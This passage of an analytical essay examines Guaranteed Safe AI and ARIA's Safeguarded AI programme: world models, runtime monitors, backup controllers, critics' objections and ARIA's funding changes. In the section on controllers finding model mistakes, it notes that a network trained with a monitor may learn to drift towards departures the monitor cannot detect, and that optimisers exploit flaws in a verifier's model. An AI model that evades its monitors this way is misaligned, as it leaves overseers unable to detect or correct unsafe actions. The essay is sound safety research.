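The miscalibrated gauge and the sudden large disturbance are counterexamples to the two premises about detection. Even the mathematical premise depends on how computers store numbers. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular library for testing software, points out that computers round them. He considers a proof irrelevant to the neural network that actually runs if it treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

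### A backup controller proven safe in the wrong model

The fourth premise has a deeper problem because engineers proved the backup controller safe in the world model, and it takes over exactly when the data have shown that model to be wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, describes the switch to a more conservative policy as "restoring the safety of the system", but the switch does so only if the conservative policy still works.

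Whether handing control to the backup controller works depends on which premise has failed. Suppose the store's level is 6, the network orders +2, and the gauge then shows 6.6. The monitor calculates r = −1.4 and raises an alarm. Someone may have withdrawn 1.4 units, in which case the backup controller can easily compensate, since it moves the level by 3 units per step. Or the pumps may have delivered only 30% of the order, with nothing else happening. The backup controller would then move the level by only 0.9 units per step, and an ordinary disturbance of 1 could push the level from 10 to 10.1. The gauge reading is the same in both cases, and the operator has to hand over control before knowing the cause.

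An alarm doesn't discredit the whole model, because most of the model's many statements can remain true when one is false. But the shared model does undermine the usual calculation for redundant equipment, which assumes independent failures. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two components fail independently, each with a probability of at most 1/n, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². For n = 1,000, that is one in a million. If both controllers need the same pumps, and the pumps fail once in 10,000 cases, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

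One reply is to give the backup controller a proof that relies on fewer assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues do in their example of a self-driving car. The backup system's world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and the system has to meet only a smaller core specification. A car can have several levels of backup. The main controller might have to obey every traffic rule, assuming that other drivers mostly do too. The backup might only have to stop without hitting anything, assuming only that other cars cannot brake or swerve harder than their tyres allow. In the store, a gravity drain would still prevent an overflow if the pumps failed.

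This reply also requires an action check that uses the backup's wider model, much like Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor. Otherwise, by the time the alarm goes off, the network may already have taken the store to a level that is safe for disturbances of up to 1 but cannot be kept safe against disturbances of 2.5. The wider check restricts the network all the time, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

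The operator could also widen the main model's set of environments until the real environment rarely falls outside it. This helps, but if the set includes everything the backup controller can handle, the first alarm will come only after conditions have exceeded the backup's limits.

Neither reply removes the problem, because the backup's wider model can be wrong too. A third controller with even fewer assumptions would help, but the last controller always relies on some assumption that nobody has proved. The best such assumption is a simple one that engineers can test directly, for example that a machine with its brakes on stays where it is.

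### Machines that can stop and systems that cannot

A robot arm that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 10 metres per second squared stops within 0.2 metres of starting to brake. If the monitor and the brake need 0.1 seconds to react, the arm travels another 0.2 metres first, so a verifier that keeps it more than 0.4 metres from a person who is standing still can always stop it in time. This relies on the arm's speed, the strength of the brake, the reaction time and the person's position. Engineers can test the first three every morning without a world model produced by AI. Once the arm has stopped, it can stay still for as long as the new proof takes.

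*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach with the example of a similar machine, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The simulation approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs, and nobody has certified how large the error can be. The paper suggests that a monitor could detect when real data deviate from the approximation and switch to a backup controller. The example involves little risk, because a stationary table-tennis robot can do nothing worse than lose the point.

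A power grid has no equivalent of the brake, because switching everything off is the harm the operator wants to avoid. On the cold evening when the cars drew 350 megawatts, losing the 400-megawatt station left the dispatcher 50 megawatts short. A backup controller cannot produce the missing power, but it can disconnect 50 megawatts of demand, preferably the chargers if they have remote switches, and otherwise a district with homes in it. This can stop the shortage from spreading, but some people still lose their supply. The backup controller therefore meets a weaker specification than the main one, such as "the whole grid does not collapse" instead of "supply meets demand". Any guarantee that covers the time after an alarm is limited to that weaker specification.

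An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can land. The difference this makes is easy to calculate from a formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, and a controller is proven to meet its specification in the model for n steps, it will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the backup's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any given minute. An aircraft that needs 40 minutes to reach an airport then faces a risk of up to 0.04% from model error. For a grid that runs on its backup controller for a week while engineers revise the model, the risk is about 9.6%.

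Dalrymple and colleagues also propose deploying an AI system only for a limited period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless verification succeeds again. This suits aircraft, because flights end anyway. On a grid, the safe mode would have to be the backup controller, which relies on the same premises as before.

### A controller that finds the model's mistakes

The formula is useful only if ε is a limit that holds whatever the controller does. Engineers are more likely to estimate how often the model was wrong in the past, under a different controller. A capable controller compares many plans by their predicted results, so errors in the predictions affect which plan it chooses.

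Suppose an AI dispatcher chooses among 1,000 plans each day, and the world model is right about 999 of them. The remaining plan sends 600 megawatts down a line that can carry only 500, because the model overstates the line's capacity. This plan looks cheapest because it uses capacity that doesn't exist. A dispatcher that chose at random would pick it about once in 1,000 days, but one that looks for the lowest cost picks it every day. The action check does not block it, because the verifier calculates with the same wrong capacity.

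This can happen without any hostile intent from the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar effect for safety specifications, which they call Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system plans well. The same reasoning applies to the world model. Human attackers also look for whatever a proof leaves out. According to the paper, they have broken into formally verified computer systems through physical properties of the hardware.

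If the model is right, optimisation does no damage, because the proof covers every plan the verifier allows. In the store, problems arise when the disturbance depends on the controller's own actions. Suppose adding more than 4 units in one step bursts a joint and opens a leak of 3.5 units per step. Human operators never added more than 2, so their records contain no sign of this. To save money, the network pumps in bursts while electricity is cheap. At level 0, the admission rule allows it to add 6. The joint bursts, the monitor raises an alarm at the next reading, and the backup controller takes over, but the store is losing water faster than the controller can pump it in.

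As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification for world models derived from the laws of physics to require that the system never leave the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate. In the store, the operator could limit the network to 2 units per step, the most anyone has tried. This would have saved the joint, but it also gives up the savings. Dalrymple wants controllers that outperform existing operations, and some of the improvement will come from doing things nobody has done before. The operator could raise the limit slowly, to 2.5 units for a month and then to 3, and inspect the joints each time.

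The cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues should have a similar effect. The theory that the joint bursts at 4 units and the theory that it holds fit the old records equally well, so neither becomes less plausible until someone tests the joint at 4 units. If both theories count as credible, the guardrail uses the more pessimistic one and blocks the action. This works only if a person or an AI system has included the theory that the joint bursts in the collection.

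Training the network with the monitor switched on could make undetected departures from the model more likely. Each alarm switches control to a slower backup controller, so a network that learns from its performance learns to avoid alarms. It can do this by staying within the model or by drifting towards departures that the monitor cannot detect. Developers could reduce the risk of undetected departures by keeping a few monitors out of training and using them only in tests and operation.

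The environment can also change in response to the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. They use this to argue against relying on road tests, but a world model built from the same observations would become outdated for the same reason.

### Critics and defenders

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to machines in the world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. But Mars missions have failed about half the time, and an analysis he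 cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

The rover example is a weaker objection than it seems, because the engineers never tried to verify a model of the landing. It shows that a proof about software achieves little by itself, which is why Dalrymple wants a world model. Dickson's examples from biology are stronger, because they concern whether anyone could build the model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with two billion atoms. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years.

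A comment published with Dickson's essay argues that he attacks a position Dalrymple and colleagues do not hold, because they proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Their paper does propose this, but it also proposes an AI agent that would use a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to check that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit. Dickson's objection applies only to the second proposal.

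Hatfield-Dodds makes a shorter objection that I think is harder to answer. He says that showing an AI system is safe is still a problem, and that the approach has only "moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, which is partly unknown. He would prefer to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

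*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. A model that contains only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without predicting the exact temperature. It therefore doesn't need complete measurements of the starting conditions, which Dickson considers unobtainable for most threats from AI. This answers the demand for a simulation of every cell well, if a crude limit is enough. For a new virus, the only defensible crude limit might be that every unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, which would block most research. The reply doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still has to show that the temperature will stay below 50.

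Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the gatekeeper's model has to cover every route an attacker might take, while the attacker needs to predict only one that works. People also have to be able to read the gatekeeper's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

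Their more general reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage over an informal threat model because the operator can monitor explicit beliefs and a regulator can dispute them, but it does not make the beliefs more likely to be true. If every method relies on uncertain beliefs, that is a reason to distrust precise risk figures from all of them, including this one.

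The record of bridge building supports a moderate version of the defence. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theoretical understanding has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Models evidently make real structures safer, but these failure rates come from observing real bridges and could not have been established by a proof in a model.

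Dickson's last objection is that even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. He expects that checking this would require continuous physical inspections. Ammann has since accepted that the problem is open. In the 2026 thesis, she writes that anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it pertains to the system in question.

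### ARIA's choice of applications

Dalrymple answered doubts about world models by choosing applications where a good model is possible. For an early demonstration, he wanted areas that are "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus and detailed measurements that are not too difficult to make. The problem should be hard mainly because it has many interacting parts. He also wanted areas that are "predictable in principle", where small differences at the start do not grow enough to ruin the prediction. If errors in the store's level doubled at every step, a gauge error of 0.01 would grow to more than 10 within ten steps, and a model that allowed for an error that large would be useless.

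These criteria make it more likely that departures will show in the data and that engineers can revise the model correctly. They do not address the backup controller, and none of Dalrymple's criteria covers whether the system can stop safely or how long it can run without its main controller. Another criterion, a need for high trust, favours safety-critical systems, many of which, like the grid, cannot simply stop.

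The existing controller that he wants as a baseline could also be the best available backup for a grid. A dispatch system that has worked for twenty years has a track record that does not depend on the new world model, although it covers only the conditions of those years.

The applications Dalrymple was exploring fit his criteria to different degrees. Power dispatch fits well, except for customer behaviour. Weather prediction and the planning of research and development fit less well, because weather is very sensitive to starting conditions and research planning involves little settled science.

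Cybersecurity, which Ammann puts first, suits this approach better than most applications because a program's surroundings consist largely of software and hardware that people designed. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter designed to carry a crew. For scientific models of poorly understood causes, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would give up the claim about the real world, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the climate or an epidemic.

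### A bound on harm or a conditional proof

On a strong reading, the design guarantees that the probability of harm in the real world stays below a stated limit. The operator must then add the risk of model error to the risk p in the proof. If the operator allots 1 in 10,000 per day to model error, and there is one step per minute, the limit per step is about 1 in 14 million, the same as for the risk of each action. To be 95% confident of meeting this limit from experience alone, the operator would need about 43 million steps without an error, which would take 82 years. Ten thousand identical stores could collect that many steps in three days, but those days might not include a storm.

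The operator therefore needs physical reasons for each premise, such as the size of the factory's pipe, as well as experience. The strong reading also requires a main controller that keeps the system in conditions the evidence covers, and a backup controller whose premises are unlikely to fail at the same time as the main controller's. Engineers could plausibly provide all this for the robot arm in an enclosed workspace. For a national grid, they would need defensible limits on what millions of customers might do, and a backup controller that still works when customers exceed those limits.

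On a modest reading, the combined design keeps the risk to at most p as long as the environment stays within the set that the proof covers. If a monitored premise fails, the system switches to a controller that relies on fewer premises, which should reduce the harm, though nobody has proved by how much. This reading requires a valid proof, a list of premises that people can read, and evidence that the monitor and the backup controller prevent more harm than they cause.

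That evidence is needed because false alarms can add risk. The operator who monitored 200 premises with a simple alarm rule could expect about 158 false alarms a year. If each switch to the backup controller had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an outage, false alarms would add a risk of about 0.16% a year, and the monitor would have to prevent more risk than that to be worthwhile. Engineers could measure the risk added and the risk prevented by introducing faults into a simulator, and later into a small real system, and comparing the results with and without the monitor.

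ARIA's wording has moved towards the modest reading. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted audited models that could serve as "ground truth" about what might occur in the deployment environment. Ammann writes of planning tools with guarantees "relative to a formal model". Dickson expects something close to this from formal verification, with cars and drones becoming safer by generating and checking proofs on board about their approximate world models. Hatfield-Dodds also wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of safety research. The remaining dispute is over how much of the portfolio it deserves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* claims only that the approach merits serious investment, without predicting that it will succeed.

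## What ARIA has funded, dropped and left unspecified

Someone has to build the runtime checks and backup controllers before such comparisons are possible, and ARIA had planned to pay one organisation to do much of this work. In June 2025 it offered £18 million for a single British non-profit to carry out all the programme's machine-learning research from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had until 1 October and needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

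ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple explains why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed in a later call. Dalrymple doesn't date the conversation but places it close to the application deadline, so ARIA may have stopped the selection weeks before it published the interview.

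### Why ARIA changed course

Dalrymple's reason was the speed of progress in frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Every new one over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would "come online soon by default", and that a dedicated team was therefore worth much less. He preferred to improve the tools that future models would use.

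This argument is strongest for proof search. ARIA later cited a test in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs for 12,504 formal specifications and prove the programs correct. They succeeded in 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The test covered proofs about software, not about a neural network controlling a power grid. But a proof checker can check a proof from any source, so an operator can use whichever model is best at the time.

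The argument is weaker for action checks and backup controllers. An action check has to finish before the next decision, and a backup controller has to suit a particular machine. Frontier models may soon help engineers write both, and better general models could make building, installing and testing them much cheaper, but somebody still has to do that work for each grid.

Ammann adds a second reason in the 2026 thesis: timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The original plan depended on such a consensus. Dalrymple hoped that states and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until they had brought the risks under control. In his simplified game-theoretic model, their willingness to do so depended on how many years this would take and what share of unconstrained AI's profit they could still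 earn in the meantime. He put expectations at the time at 30 years and 3%, which made cooperation undesirable. A successful programme might change them to 13 years and 6%, which would make cooperation a rational choice.

For the applications, ARIA gives a related reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

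These political reasons weaken the case for the gatekeeper as a basis for international agreement. They hardly affect the engineering, because a grid operator needs a backup controller whether or not other countries use gatekeepers.

ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application instead. Dalrymple expected quicker results there. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which have replaced dedicated wires with internet connections. The choice of cybersecurity reversed ARIA's August 2024 decision to leave verified software out of its call for applications because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable.

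### What the cancelled area contained

ARIA divides the programme into technical areas (TAs). In 2024 and 2025, TA1 was "scaffolding", TA2 was machine learning and TA3 was applications. Ammann then removed machine learning, renamed TA1 "tooling" and renumbered applications as TA2. "TA2" therefore refers to the cancelled machine learning research in documents from 2025, but to the cybersecurity projects in the 2026 thesis.

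The machine-learning area had four objectives for its AI systems: writing world models, reasoning with them, verifying actions or plans against a safety specification, and training controllers. The last objective included backup policies and monitoring the quantities used in a certificate. When ARIA cancelled the area, it therefore cut the part of the programme that was meant to develop the action check and the backup controller. Tooling still includes the version control system and the comparison of incoming data with the world model.

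The tooling work also still includes some support for backup controllers. In April 2024 ARIA wanted a modelling language able to describe controllers that switch between neural networks, as in a simplex architecture. In February 2025 it suggested that the software teams, if they had the capacity, might also turn such a controller into a program that carries out exactly the function in the proof. An engineer who already has a backup controller may eventually be able to describe and verify it with these tools, but the organisation that was to develop general methods for training one does not exist.

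The April 2024 call outlined the backup controller's task, which was to ensure safety from anywhere in a region that included every state the advanced AI system could reach within a short time. For the store, that region includes every level that the network and the disturbances could produce over the next few steps. Dalrymple considered this approach the most promising way to train certifiable systems.

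Ammann still names a certified combination of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a possible application. As the tools mature, she expects to move towards physical systems of this kind, but ARIA has dropped the call that would have funded them.

### Budgets and milestones

The largest amounts come from ARIA's calls for proposals, which give ceilings or estimates and not actual spending.

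| Call | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, April 2024 | Up to £3.5 million for the first year and about £1.9 million for the second | ARIA funded 22 projects. |
| Applications, August 2024 | £5.4 million for the first phase and £8.2 or £8.4 million for the second (the call contains both figures) | ARIA let the first phase finish and dropped the second. |
| Software and interfaces, February 2025 | £14.2 million | Work continues. |
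| Machine learning, June 2025 | £18 million | ARIA cancelled the award and moved the money to tooling. |
| Cybersecurity, May 2026 | £20 million | ARIA reopened the call in September 2026. |

Excluding the second phase of applications, these amounts add up to £63 million, but ARIA still describes the programme as backed by £59 million. A call can spend less than its ceiling, and some of the £18 million may eventually have gone to cybersecurity, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. The 2026 thesis contains no breakdown that would settle this.

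The June 2025 call also set out a timetable for the whole programme:

- In May 2026, the machine-learning organisation would approve the requirements for the software and interfaces.
- In July 2026, ARIA would narrow the applications down to between two and four.
- In September 2026, the theory teams would hand over a full specification of the modelling and proof languages.
- In August or September 2027, the software teams would finish their work, and the machine-learning organisation would take over maintenance.
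- By the end of 2027, the application teams would deliver products or pilot deployments.

Without a machine-learning organisation, nobody could approve the requirements or take over maintenance as planned. Ammann lists the maintenance and governance of the tools after 2027 among her unanswered questions. The shift to cybersecurity also replaced the two application milestones, leaving only those for the language specification and the software.

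ARIA wanted the specification to be a single document as long as a dissertation, with one lead author. In May 2026 Ammann still described it as an aim, and ARIA calls it an "intended output" in its list of theory projects. Neither page reports a handover to the software teams. A late handover would matter because the timetable gives the teams only about a year to implement the languages.

The software and interface projects were due to start in June 2025, with a review after 12 months at which ARIA could end them. To pass, the software teams had to show that they could collect and define the requirements, and the interface teams had to design and test a small set of interfaces. ARIA stated on its programme page that contracts, funding and objectives in this area had not changed, but it wrote this before the 2026 thesis, and so before the reviews were due. Ammann's description of tooling as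 "fully funded" in May 2026 also came before they were due. ARIA's pages do not report the results of the reviews.

### Funded projects and their results

ARIA lists 15 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The closed projects did not necessarily fail, because the first round of funding was due to end in September 2025.

Several of the active projects concern certificates. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads one on *supermartingale certificates*. These prove claims about systems with random behaviour by using a quantity that never grows on average, like the share price in Bengio and colleagues' argument. Alessandro Abate at Oxford leads SAINT, a project on the formal certification of AI agents. He and Giacobbe had already worked together on a 2021 paper about neural networks that serve as Lyapunov functions. Radu Calinescu at the University of York, whose earlier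 work on verification during operation produced the medical example, leads ULTIMATE, a framework for modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour.

David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci lead separate projects on the mathematics of combining systems. Their joint paper on assume-guarantee reasoning is the clearest result so far for re-verification, although engineers still need software that applies it to a real system.

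None of the 22 project titles mentions monitoring or version control. ARIA assigned monitoring to the interface teams, so its absence is unsurprising. But version control belongs partly to theory, since ARIA asked in its April 2024 call for languages in which a small change to a component requires only a small change to the certificate.

ARIA asked the teams on the first application projects to find out what customers needed, collect data and test problems, and write models and specifications by hand. The projects were not meant to produce a working controller. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took part, and Oxford led two of the projects.

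ARIA describes the results of one application project, SAILS, in which the start-up HASH studies pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the field, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners on products. This work is useful preparation for a world model, because people who run a supply chain know which delays and shortages the model has to include. It provides no evidence about whether a monitor would detect that the model was wrong, or whether a backup controller could then take over.

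In the second phase, two to four teams would have built a proof of concept and then a product that customers could deploy. ARIA considered extensions for a few first-phase teams that had made exceptional progress, but it has not replaced the second phase for physical systems.

The cybersecurity projects instead use attacks to find false assumptions. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams", which write security software and prove it correct, and one independent "red team", which attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing their next target. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit a route that real attackers use, and an assumption may fail once the software is in use.

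This cycle resembles model revision because evidence from outside the proof can lead people to correct its premises. But a red team works for a week at a time on software under development, whereas a model monitor would have to work continuously on a deployed system. The claims are also narrower than those about a grid. ARIA excludes attacks that rely on wrong settings, compromised suppliers, physical signals from the hardware or deceiving people.

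One of ARIA's example targets, the control software for a private network based on WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections, comes close to the problem of proving safety again. The proof has to show that only authorised devices can reach each other, even when the operator adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. One proof would cover all these changes in advance, much as one proof for the store covers every disturbance limit from 0 to 3. That proof wouldn't cover a change to the assumptions about WireGuard itself.

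The first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026. ARIA reopened the call that month, with decisions on the new applications due on 30 November. It also said it would announce the successful teams from the first round "in the coming months".

### Plans and deliveries, part by part

The last column of the next table is based on ARIA's programme pages and the paper by Capucci and Myers. Individual teams may have released papers or code that ARIA's pages don't mention, so a part marked "no release reported" may still exist.

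| Part | Plan in 2024–25 | 2026 thesis | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action check | AI systems that verify each action or plan, in the machine-learning area | A "runtime monitor" in a possible application, which could check actions, data or both | No release reported. ARIA cancelled the area responsible. |
| Backup controller | A backup policy with stronger guarantees, in the machine-learning area | Part of the same possible application | No release reported. ARIA cancelled the area responsible. |
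| Model monitor | Comparison of data with the model (interfaces) and monitoring of quantities in the certificate (machine learning) | Comparison of data with the model, as defence in depth | No release reported. The interface software is due in 2027. |
| Versioned models | A version control system for world models and specifications | The same, with merges that respect the model's structure and changes that can require a proof | No release reported. The software is due in 2027. |
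| Incremental proof checking | Small changes to a component should need only small changes to certificates | Adding a fact should not require checking everything again | A theorem on combining proofs, by Capucci and Myers. The software is due in 2027. |
| Full procedure from alarm to redeployment | Separate tools for monitoring, revising models and checking proofs | Workflows for updating models, specifications and guarantees | No release reported |

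### What the calls and the thesis leave open

To follow the full procedure, an operator would need to know when to raise an alarm, how long engineers may take to find a new proof, what the system may do in the meantime, and who may put the main controller back in charge. The 2024 calls for theory and applications and the 2026 thesis do not specify any of these, although some passages come close.

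None of the three documents gives an alarm threshold or a method for choosing one. They cover limits on the probability of harm, but such a limit doesn't determine how far the data may depart from the model. In the theory call, ARIA also asks for a way to prove that one model approximates another within a stated distance. Engineers could use this to work out how large an error the safety proof can tolerate, but they would still need a rule for comparing the model with noisy readings.

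There is no time limit on finding a new proof either. The theory call's requirement for small changes to certificates should save time, and Ammann wants checking to be fast enough for AI agents to work at their own pace. Neither gives engineers a deadline to compare with how long a backup controller can keep the system safe.

The two 2024 calls mention "run-time monitoring and interventions" without specifying the interventions. Dalrymple's revised thesis requires a switch to the backup policy when verification of the main policy fails. A failed action check can end at the next step, when the main controller proposes something safer, but a false premise stays false until somebody revises the model. The three documents contain no rule on how long the backup controller may run alone in the meantime, or on how much performance the operator may give up.

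The 2024 plans go further on the authority to redeploy. Dalrymple wanted social scientists to develop processes through which stakeholders would make "go/no-go decisions about any new deployment". Both 2024 calls describe this as future work and don't name a final decision-maker. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann asks how institutions can keep AI-enabled research accountable and open to challenge, but she no longer lists decisions about individual deployments. These documents therefore leave open whether an operator, a regulator or the stakeholders would approve a return to service.

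A research funder has good reason not to fix these numbers for everyone, since a grid needs different ones from a robot arm, which can simply be stopped. It could still require each application team to state its own. The August 2024 call's criteria for teams developing products covered their test problems, understanding of customers, data, evaluation methods, path to deployment and fit with the other areas, but not a plan for handling a wrong model. The teams would probably have had to write one for the pilot deployments planned for the second phase.

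Such a plan can be short. For the store, it would need only the alarm limit of 1, a one-week deadline for the new proof, an instruction to close the valve on the factory's pipe if disturbances exceed 3, and permission for the engineer on duty to approve any new limit up to 3.
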